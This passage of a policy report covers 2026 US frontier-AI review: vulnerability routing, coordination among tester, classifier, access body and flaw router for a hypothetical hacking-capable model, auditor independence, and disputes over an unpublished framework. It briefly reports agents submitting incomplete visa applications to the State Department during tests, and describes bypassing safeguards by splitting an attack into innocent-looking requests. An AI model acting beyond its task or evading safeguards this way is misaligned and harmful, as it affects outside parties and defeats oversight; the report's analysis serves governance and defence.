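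CISA and CERT/CC should receive the reports, and the NSA should not see an unrepaired flaw just because somebody reported it to Gold Eagle. The NSA could help by telling CISA which kinds of software hostile states are attacking. The Treasury could do the same for banks. CISA has lost over 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, so it would need more staff and money to handle the reports well.

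### Compulsory reporting in China and the European Union

China's rules let the state learn of flaws much earlier. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, whether or not they have a patch. The rules also forbid people to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Later that year the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, reportedly because the company had reported a flaw in the widely used Log4j software to its American maintainer without promptly telling the ministry.

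The ministry shares reports with China's police ministry and national cyber response centre. This could help officials protect Chinese networks, but it also gives the state a steady supply of unpatched flaws. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws. That is plausible, though outsiders can't trace a particular attack to a particular report.

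The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires reporting in a narrower set of cases. From 11 September 2026, makers must report a flaw when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it in their product. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a repair or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

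The European trigger would not have applied to the PHP flaws in August, because there was no sign of an attack. A Chinese-style rule covering the maintainers would have required a report within two days, more than two months before the patch. Europe's approach still creates a valuable collection of unrepaired flaws, but at least one attacker already knows about each one. If Congress makes reporting compulsory, it should copy the European trigger.

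### The cryptography disclosures

A weakness in cryptography is harder to report to the right people than an ordinary flaw, because many products may rely on the same mathematics and no single maintainer can repair them all. On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA announced that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but didn't name the affected systems.

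The NSA's own statement the same day sounded more alarming. It called the discoveries, together with future quantum computers, a "significant threat" and told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues that the statements concern different questions. An attacker may be unable to read a message today but can store it and decrypt it years later. This explanation is reasonable because the NSA has to protect secrets that may matter for decades.

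The NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the research Anthropic had published two days earlier, according to a US official cited in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official declined to identify the companies behind that discovery. Anthropic's research concerned structured lattices, a type of mathematics behind some of the new encryption meant to resist quantum computers, and the company said its results had no practical consequences for today's systems.

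Sen reports in *NSA says AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* that Anthropic shared its findings with the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them. This is better than telling only the government, because outside experts can check the mathematics and have no intelligence mission. The other discovery may also have gone to such experts, but the government has not said so.

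The NSA's record gives reasons for both trust and suspicion. In 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, instead of keeping it for spying. But documents leaked in 2013 led many cryptographers to conclude that the NSA had planted a weakness in an official standard for generating random numbers. A developer that finds a serious cryptographic weakness should therefore also tell NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, and a few independent cryptographers, and agree with them on a date for publishing the details.

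## What the bodies must tell each other and when

Suppose a developer has built an AI model, Kestrel, that is very good at hacking. Four separate bodies must deal with it before any partner gets it: a tester, a classifier, an access body and a router for software flaws. Each depends on messages from the others, so a late or careless message can spoil a review even if all four otherwise do their jobs well.

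### A 30-day illustration

This timetable is only an illustration, and its dates, scores and flaws are invented.

| Day | From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer | Tester | Access to Kestrel with reduced safeguards, and records of the developer's own tests. The 30 days begin. |
| 1 | Tester | Classifier, access body, router | The start date and the dates of later reports |
| 6 | Tester | Maintainer of a widely used mail server | Details and proof of a serious flaw that Kestrel found. The router gets a short summary. |
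| 10 | Tester | Classifier | Early result: 9 successes in 20 simulated attacks (95% range 23% to 68%) |
| 12 | Classifier | Access body | Provisional category: selected partners only |
| 15 | Router | Classifier | Kestrel's tests have produced 14 confirmed flaws, 11 of them unrepaired. No technical details. |
| 18 | Tester | Classifier, developer | Final result: 18 successes in 40 (29% to 62%), how well the safeguards held, and what the tester could not check |
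| 20 | Classifier | Developer | Draft decision with reasons |
| 22 | Developer | Classifier | Corrections and objections |
| 25 | Classifier | Everyone above except the maintainer | Final category and conditions: selected partners for 90 days, with monitoring |
| 27 | Access body | Developer, router | The approved organisations go to the developer. The router learns roughly how many new flaw reports to expect. |
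| 30 | Developer | Partners | Access to Kestrel |
| Monthly | Developer | Tester, classifier | Misuse and successful bypasses of the safeguards |

The maintainer hears about the mail-server flaw on day 6 because the repair doesn't depend on Kestrel's category. The router's message on day 15 is easier to overlook, but the classifier needs its count of unrepaired flaws because anyone who gets Kestrel could probably find the same 11.

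Executive Order 14409 settles very little of this and leaves the rest to the unpublished framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. Leaving them out is unfair, and it is also a practical problem because open-source maintainers would receive many of the messages about flaws.

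### Who needs which information

| Body | Needs | Does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | The model, the developer's test records, and later reports of misuse | The names of applicants for early access |
| Classifier | Scores, uncertainty, the strength of the safeguards, and the number of unrepaired flaws | Working exploits |
| Access body | The category, its conditions, and facts about the applicants | The model, the test problems or the flaws |
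| Router | The flaws, the affected software, and proof where the maintainer needs help | The model's weights or its scores |

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, call this kind of arrangement "differential disclosure". A developer might, for example, tell only some government agencies about a dangerous ability. They want government recipients to have good security, technical skill, the resources and authority to act, and independence. Few bodies have all four. The NSA has strong security and technical skill but has its own uses for a hacking model, while a new access body might be independent but have poor security. Giving each body only the information it needs limits the damage its weaknesses can cause.

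Under the same paper's list for cybersecurity, other developers and outside experts, as well as government, would receive descriptions of incidents in which an AI system found new flaws. Sharing these descriptions with developers and experts before the flaws are repaired is too generous, because it only adds people who could leak them. After the repair, those groups could learn a lot from the descriptions.

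Kolt and colleagues leave open whether developers should report at fixed times or when a model crosses a threshold. Kestrel's timetable sets fixed dates for reporting scores but requires flaws to be reported immediately, because a week's delay makes a score only slightly less useful but gives an attacker much more time to exploit a flaw.

Reports of misuse are the easiest messages to neglect, since they come after everyone has finished the review. Suppose the tester finds that Kestrel's safeguards block 98% of harmful requests. Two months later, the developer catches a gang that got past the safeguards by splitting an attack into 50 innocent-looking requests. Unless the developer tells the tester, the tester will use the same inadequate test on the next model.

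American arrangements for sharing this information are still incomplete. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that reports of active incidents go through existing channels, separately from the flaws that companies send to Gold Eagle. Anthropic has promised federal officials early access to its threat intelligence, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Jay Clayton, who heads the president's Super Intelligence Force, has made incident reporting a priority. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Under its reported charter, the task force is also to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to disclose breaches and attempts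 to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The government would learn more under these plans, but none of them clearly provides for sending the information back to the people who write the tests. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety results may discourage developers from testing rigorously. A duty to report misuse may likewise discourage them from looking for it, because a company that searches its records carefully will find more misuse than one that doesn't look. Officials should therefore ask how a developer searched before they compare its total with a rival's.

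### When a test finds a live flaw

The same order created the model review and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, and the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War have roles in both. Nothing in the order requires flaws found in the review to go to the clearinghouse automatically. The law firm K&L Gates, in its alert *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, describes the two as separate tracks and says Gold Eagle "does not alter" the model review. The White House launch statement doesn't mention the review. Officials may have covered this sharing in the secret framework, or may pass reports along informally.

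The order's text in the Federal Register makes the government's access to a model subject to "nondisclosure requirements", which protect the developer's secrets. A broadly worded agreement might stop a tester from telling a maintainer about a flaw the model had found in the maintainer's software. Every access agreement should state that the developer's confidentiality doesn't cover flaws in other people's software.

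The tester who finds the mail-server flaw on day 6 could report it to the maintainer, the clearinghouse or an intelligence agency. To compare them, suppose the maintainer needs 20 days to write a patch and five people there know about the flaw. The clearinghouse spends four days checking the report and involves 20 people. The intelligence agency involves ten people and takes 60 days to decide whether to pass the flaw on. Each person who knows about the flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it each day until the patch comes out.

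| First recipient | Days until a patch | Chance of a leak | Temptation to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | 20 | 1.0% | Low. The flaw may embarrass the maintainer, but a repair protects its users. |
| Clearinghouse | 24 | 5.6% | Low for a civilian body, higher if intelligence staff can read the reports |
| Intelligence agency | 80 | 8.6% | High, because the agency could use the flaw for spying |

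The leak figures are a weak argument against the intelligence agency. Its staff work under strict security, and if they were only a tenth as likely to leak as everyone else, its figure would fall to 1.8%. Delay is a stronger objection. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a new flaw within minutes, and that the security firm Mandiant found in March that patches were already arriving an average of seven days after exploits. The agency might also be tempted to keep flaws for offensive use, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the order has agencies assess how models could serve offensive as well as defensive operations.

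The best reason to tell an intelligence agency first is that it may know a hostile state is already using the flaw. But the router could ask the NSA whether it has seen attacks on the mail server without describing the flaw. The question would give the NSA a hint about where to look, but that seems acceptable if the answer could protect thousands of organisations.

If NSA staff help run the test, they will know about the flaw from the start, whichever route the tester chooses. The rule therefore has to apply to the test itself, so whoever finds a flaw in civilian software while testing a developer's model must tell the maintainer within 24 hours, without waiting for a decision under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

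A similar problem could arise at the clearinghouse. The Department of War, which includes the NSA, sponsors the Software Engineering Institute, which runs VINCE. According to K&L Gates, federally funded centres like the institute must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsors, and this may conflict with what people who submit reports expect. This doesn't mean that the NSA reads VINCE cases, but the institute's contract should explicitly prohibit it.

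The tester should therefore report flaws straight to the maintainer by default and send the router a summary, so that someone notices if nothing happens. Guidelines described by CPO Magazine advise organisations to make clear how researchers should report a flaw, including when to go first to a mediator such as CISA. The tester should normally follow the maintainer's stated policy. The router should take over if the maintainer doesn't reply within 48 hours, if many products share the faulty code, or if there are too many flaws for the maintainer to handle, such as 300 reports at once for a project with two volunteers.

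Even if a patch were released in 20 days, many mail servers would still be exposed at the end of the review. The median time to fully patch a flaw known to be under attack is 43 days, according to a Verizon report cited in *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026) by GitLab, which sells tools for this work. If the mail server followed that pattern, about half of its users would still be vulnerable on day 69. The classifier should ask whether a patch exists and how many users have installed it.

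### The cost in days and vetoes

If three bodies take ten days each, the review lasts 30 days when they work one after another and ten when they all work at once. Most real reviews would fall in between, because the body that classifies the release can't finish before it has the test results.

In Kestrel's case, testing takes 18 days, the final classification takes seven, and choosing the partners takes 15. Done one after another, these steps would take 40 days, but they take 27 because the access body starts choosing partners on day 12, using the provisional category. If that category turns out to be wrong, the access body will have wasted some effort, but saving 13 days is worth that risk.

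Vetoes have greater drawbacks. Suppose that each of the four bodies would wrongly block 5% of sound models and wrongly pass 30% of dangerous ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Sound models blocked | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 5% | 30% |
| Any one of four can block | 18.5% | 0.8% |
| Two of four must agree to block | 1.4% | 8.4% |

If each of the four bodies has a veto, a sound model gets through only if all four pass it, which has a 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, chance of happening. But very few dangerous models get through either. Requiring two objections to block a model looks better, since it blocks fewer sound models and lets through fewer dangerous ones than a single decision-maker would.

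Unfortunately, these results depend mostly on the assumption that the bodies judge independently. The access body and the router have no special knowledge of whether Kestrel is dangerous, so they would mostly rely on the tester's report. If all four bodies followed that report, every row of the table would read 5% and 30%, and the extra votes would only add delay.

The classifier alone should therefore have a veto over release. The access body may reject an applicant but not the model. The tester may declare the evidence inadequate, but this should suspend the time limit only if the developer withheld access. The router may ask for a short delay, for instance because Kestrel can easily exploit an unrepaired flaw in hospital equipment, but the classifier should decide whether to grant it. The NSA and CISA should advise.

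Outside experts can also check decisions without having the power to veto them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and applies it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors, with government agencies still making the final decision. It accepts that this takes time and money, but expects the burden to be manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and specialist staff.

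This proposal is sensible, but one of the centres it names, the Software Engineering Institute, already runs VINCE. If the institute also assessed models, it would be responsible for both finding flaws and passing them on. Flaws would reach the right people quickly, but nobody else might notice if the institute mishandled one. Another centre would be a better choice for testing.

### Disagreement, lateness and emergencies

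If a civilian test and the NSA's classified test produce different results, the classifier should receive both, along with a joint note on how the tests differed. It could act on the more worrying result for up to 14 days while another team repeats the testing. If the classifier decides against the tester's conclusion, it should give its reasons in a signed statement, and the tester should be free to attach a dissent.

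The router should make the final decision on telling maintainers about flaws. A developer might want to delay the mail-server report to keep Kestrel's existence secret, but the report doesn't have to name the model.

If each of the four bodies meets its deadline 90% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will be late in about 34% of reviews. A late tester should send whatever results it has, and the classifier should allow for the greater uncertainty. Whether a missed final deadline leads to release by default should depend on how easily the developer could reverse the release. If the access body is late, the developer could begin by giving access to organisations approved for an earlier model.

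Somebody also has to notice repeated delays. De Mooy proposes three measures for a reviewing agency that fails to publish its reports: a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress, a public log of any waivers or extensions, and a scheme that eventually expires unless legislators renew it. The same measures would suit an agency that keeps missing its deadlines.

In an emergency, one body may need to act before it can consult the others. The time limits below are suggestions.

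| Emergency | Who may act alone | Permitted action | Limit | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers bypass a released model's safeguards | The developer, or the classifier if the developer refuses | Block the affected ability, or withdraw the model if nothing less works | 72 hours, with one signed extension of 14 days | An official outside the classifier's agency |
| A test reaches outside systems | Whoever runs the test | Stop the test, close the connection and tell the victims within 24 hours | Until someone independent confirms that the test environment is secure | A body that took no part in the test |
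| Attackers exploit a flaw before a patch is ready | The router | Publish a warning and any temporary protection | None, because nobody can withdraw a public warning | An inspector general, within 30 days |
| An outsider gets in through a partner's account | The developer | Suspend the account | Seven days | The access body |

The router's power to publish early would have been useful in October. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws in the hours before the public announcement, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026). Secrecy no longer protected users by then, and it prevented them from taking precautions.

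The evidence required for an emergency measure should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* (2026) notes that CISA gave federal agencies three days on 26 October to repair the PHP flaws, although the security company CrowdStrike had reported on 23 October that it had seen no successful attacks. CISA was right not to wait, because agencies would have needed the patch anyway. Withdrawing a model from every customer is much more disruptive, so it calls for better evidence or a very short time limit.

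If the limits in the table had applied when Fable 5 was shut down on 12 June, they would have required a signed explanation by 15 June and ended the shutdown by 29 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, so Anthropic's customers would have got the model back only slightly sooner. But they could have learned the reasons within three days, and an official outside the Commerce Department would have examined the decision while the shutdown was still in force.

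The president could order agencies to follow such limits without waiting for Congress. He could also waive them whenever they became inconvenient.

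## Safeguards against developer influence and government misuse

Time limits and signed explanations help only if reviewers can reach unwelcome conclusions without losing their jobs or their access to the model. Developers and officials can pressure reviewers in different ways, so a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. The table matches each channel of influence with an example from 2026 and its most direct safeguard.

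| Who has it | Channel | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Money | Companies hire their own auditors under the White House Accord | Payment from a common fund |
| Developers | Expertise | Three companies commented on the draft review framework | Open comment on drafts |
| Developers | Control of access | Companies can limit or drop outside testers | A legal right of access |
| Developers | Future jobs | Companies pay testers far more than governments do | Waiting periods between jobs |
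| Governments | Appointments | CAISI lost its new director within days | Fixed terms |
| Governments | Budgets | CAISI depends on about $10 million a year | Funding set for several years |
| Governments | Secrecy | The review framework remains unpublished | Published procedures, and outside reviewers with security clearances |
| Governments | Contracts | The Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute | Judicial review |
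| Governments | Legal threats | Export controls took two Anthropic models offline | Written reasons and an appeal |

Some of this influence is useful. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave officials feedback on a draft of the framework, and these companies are well placed to judge whether a test is practical. But few others had the chance to comment. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that staff from the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House meetings in early August. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open-source AI, had met President Trump and the Commerce Secretary. The framework under discussion left out open models. Officials may have had other reasons for leaving them out, but outsiders can't tell without a public record of who asked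 for what.

The government could also acquire a financial interest in developers. ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* reports that Trump spoke warmly of the government taking stakes in AI companies, which he said "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". A government that owned part of a developer would profit from approving its models and delaying competitors' models. None of the safeguards in the table removes that conflict, so the simplest rule is that a government that reviews releases should not own shares in AI companies.

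### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, a court required highly polluting plants to be audited yearly by a private firm, which measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked disqualification for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, less than a proper audit usually cost, so auditors were probably skipping measurements.

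Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the regulator. Half the plants, selected at random, entered a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
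- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how well its readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that plants met the legal limit 29% of the time, often with a reading just below it. The new system cut false reports by 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the character of the firm. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

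The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed, though Duflo and colleagues found some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

Paying auditors from a common fund would be easy to copy in AI. Developers could pay in by a fixed formula, and a separate body could hire the auditors. Under the White House Accord, each company will instead hire its own auditor, which is essentially the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. AI auditors work under much closer public scrutiny, so they may well be more honest, but they have the same incentive to please the client.

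Random assignment is harder to copy because few firms can test a frontier model, and their skills differ. A lottery might assign a team of biologists to test a model's hacking ability. The fund could draw only from firms qualified to test for the danger in question and exclude any with financial ties to the developer. But if that leaves three firms, the developer can build relationships with all three before the draw.

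Repeat checks are easier for AI models than for factories in one respect, because a developer can save the exact version the auditor tested, while a factory's pollution changes from day to day. The second team still needs access to the model, and a 20% repeat rate is too low when there are few audits. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified ten readings had about an 11% chance that none of them would be repeated. An AI auditor who wrote three dishonest reports in a year would avoid a repeat check about 51% of the time. Repeating half of all reports would lower this to 12.5%, and it would make sense to repeat every report that clears a model for release.

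Paying testers for accuracy would suit results that another team can reproduce, such as how often a model completes a simulated attack, but not judgements about whether managers listen to warnings. Two honest teams can get quite different scores from ten attempts each, so the fund should penalise only differences too large to be due to chance.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could fine or close a plant. The Accord has nothing comparable, so an honest audit might change little. David Robinson, who recently left a senior job on OpenAI's safety team, called the Accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Associated Press article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

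### Pressure on the government's tester

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a Commerce official as saying that the department had "decided to move in a different direction", and describes Burns as still going through onboarding. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that he left four days into the job.

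The fuller explanation comes from the Washington Post, which, according to Tom's Hardware, reported that White House officials were concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic during the administration's dispute with the company. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, also citing the Post, adds that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked at Anthropic. The removal is well established, but the reason for it rests mainly on the Post's reporting.

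Burns's recent job at Anthropic was a conflict of interest, because CAISI tests the company's models. But he had given up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country for the post, and he could have recused himself from those tests. He had also worked for OpenAI, yet the reported concern was only about Anthropic, so the political dispute seems to have been at least part of the reason.

Fall resigned in July after about three months. The Daily Signal reports that Arvind Raman, who directs NIST, CAISI's parent institute, then also became acting head of CAISI.

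By then CAISI had also stopped publishing reports on AI models. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause them while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's headline linked the pause to growing national security concerns. No written instruction seems to be public, but the reports had not resumed by November. If the pause was meant to last only until the framework was ready, the reason for it ended in August.

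National security is a good reason to withhold a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network, but a weaker reason to withhold every result. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supports the administration's security aims, asked the administration in a letter to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI's reports on flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

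In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials will alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. Both could happen, and more money would improve CAISI's testing without making it freer to publish awkward results.

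### The fight over the unpublished framework

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It sued all four on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The complaint cites a White House official who accepted that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

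In September the two sides reached an agreement over the request, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. On 30 October the government nevertheless withheld everything it had found, 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary of the government's letter by a small news site, describes three kinds of record:

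| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a law on sharing cyber threats, and internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order from May, offered as the record on legal authority | 7 pages | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, from 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security, the same cyber law, and confidential business information |

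The government's claim that the framework is a national security secret is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the national security exemption from disclosure covers only classified information. Officials may have classified the document later, or the official may have been wrong. No court ruling on the exemptions seems to be public.

The government says it took the partners' names from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence, and the messages told companies which partners it had cleared. This fits press reports in June that officials were approving customers case by case.

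On 9 September, a coalition of 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made a similar request directly to the president. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition accepted that officials may need to withhold some parts but asked for the standards, requirements and structure of the review. The White House has not published them, and its October reply to Protect Democracy suggests it doesn't plan to.

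The coalition argues that a framework known only to the largest companies could strengthen their hold on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at the August meeting, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies that have read the rules can plan their tests and launch dates around them, while smaller rivals have to guess. Axios reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". A day later, The Daily Signal reported that officials were considering extending it to open models. Developers of open-weight models especially need to know the rules because they can't undo a release.

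Being left out can also help a developer, because an open-weight company that the framework doesn't cover avoids the 30-day wait. Many small companies are too far from the frontier ever to face a review. Being left out hurts them more as customers than as developers. Protect Democracy's complaint that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners is stronger than the one about testing.

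Neither Protect Democracy nor the coalition insists on seeing the test problems, and the usual objection to disclosure, that developers could train their models to beat a published test, applies only to those problems. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made the same distinction to The Daily Signal, saying there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Keeping the rules from everyone else also does very little to stop developers from exploiting the procedure, for example by holding a model just short of "state of the art", because the companies best placed to do that have already seen the rules.

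### What each remedy would have changed in 2026

A fixed term for CAISI's director would have helped Burns only if Congress had also limited the grounds for dismissal, and how far Congress may do so is a contested constitutional question. The FBI's director has a ten-year term, yet Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. If Burns was still going through onboarding, his term might not have started. A fixed term would not have kept Fall from resigning, and it would have kept CAISI's reports coming out only if the same law let the director publish without permission. Congress has not yet given the office a permanent legal basis, which a fixed term would require.

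Separate funding would protect a tester whose superiors threaten its budget. No such threat has come to light in 2026, but the staff of an office with $10 million a year could easily feel dependent without one. Secure funding would not have saved Burns or reversed the order to stop publishing. If a levy on developers provided the money, the law should fix the rate and prevent developers from choosing their tester, so that they could not seek a lenient one as Countrywide did.

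A one-year ban on moving between developers and CAISI would have excluded Burns from the start. The outcome would have been the same, but the rule would have applied equally to someone from Google, and Burns would have known about it before he moved house. But a ban would also exclude many of the few people who can do the work. It would be better to require most testers to sell their shares, stay out of tests of a former employer for a year, and wait a year before joining a company they have tested. A director is a harder case, because a director who couldn't deal with Anthropic would be kept from much of the job. None of these rules would have affected the export controls.

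Inspectors general are internal watchdogs who can read secret files and report to Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general could have examined whether the June letter to Anthropic was retaliation and who silenced CAISI. The inquiry would probably have come too late to speed the models' return, but the prospect of one might have made officials more careful. But a president can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. White House offices generally have no inspector general. This is a large gap because one of those offices, the National Cyber Director's, was exchanging the trusted-partner lists with companies.

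Outside experts with security clearances could check the NSA's benchmark for errors and judge whether the secret reason for a decision is sound. In June, they could have compared Amazon's findings with Anthropic's claim that weaker models did just as well. They could then have announced a one-line conclusion without revealing the technique, but they could not have told the public much more. The government grants the clearances, so it could exclude critics by denying them clearance. Reviewers should therefore serve fixed terms, and a body other than the agency under review should choose them.

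Published statistics would have shown how many organisations had early access and how long each review took. They are much less useful for detecting a grudge against a developer, because officials review so few models. Suppose officials review 12 models in a year and delay five, including three of the four from one developer. If they chose five at random, they would delay at least three of that developer's models about 15% of the time. Statistics would be more useful for detecting bias in the choice of partners, because there are roughly 100 of them.

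A duty to give written reasons would have had more effect on the June shutdown than any safeguard above. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. The letter did not explain the security concern. With a specific explanation, the company could have started on the right repair at once. Officials can still give empty reasons, such as "a different direction", so the duty should require them to name the law, the evidence and the change that would end the restriction.

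A requirement to give formal reasons would not have covered the request to OpenAI, because the company accepted it without an order. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators asked how the administration records model changes that it requests informally, especially when a company might face export controls if it refuses. Keeping a log of such requests would take little work, and officials would have to consider how each one might look later.

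The senators also asked about notice, the chance to submit technical evidence, and appeal. A quick appeal to an official outside the Commerce Department could have let Anthropic present its comparison with weaker models while the shutdown was still in force. It would not have helped OpenAI, which had no order to appeal, and it could have helped the American defenders who lost access to Mythos 5 only if customers could appeal too.

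Courts have the best record of stopping government action in 2026. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked the Department of War's supply-chain designation of Anthropic and Trump's order that federal agencies stop using the company's models. The department had imposed the designation in a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Lin described punishing Anthropic for publicising the dispute as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to The Decoder's *Federal judge blocks Trump's ban on Anthropic AI models*. Mayrell (2026), in *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now*, reports that by 6 April the government had told the court that it had restored agencies' access to Anthropic's products. The government also appealed, so the protection was only temporary.

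The June export controls would have been much harder to challenge. The law Commerce probably used largely exempts its decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. To prove retaliation, Anthropic would have needed evidence of motive. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes bad personal relations between the company and the administration, which would have supported the claim. But the White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. If so, the government had a reason that a judge would be reluctant to second-guess. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, probably before any court could have heard the full case.

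## Proposals for a lasting division of tasks and an end to the transition

Several organisations have proposed lasting replacements for the June 2026 arrangement. They agree that someone other than the developer should examine frontier models, and disagree most about who, if anyone, should be allowed to stop a release. Most of them propose little on early access or software flaws.

### Who could stop a release

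The Federation of American Scientists would change the least, keeping the order's voluntary review and adding two reforms. The Department of War would designate federally funded research centres as outside assessors, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

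The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't need developers' money. But each has long-term ties to a sponsoring agency, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains. The four centres the Federation names already work with the agencies that set the benchmark, so they may be reluctant to tell the NSA that its test is wrong.

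OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on the day Trump signed the order. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once the office has enough staff and skill, to require a CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release without penalty.

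In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows OpenAI's title, Khan (2026) accepts that avoiding a single government censor has value. But she objects that the plan removes the only hard stop and that its deadline rule would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. She would prefer a time-limited extension. She also points out that developers would help write CAISI's methods and supply some of the measurements, so even a neutral law would rest on benchmarks that the industry had shaped.

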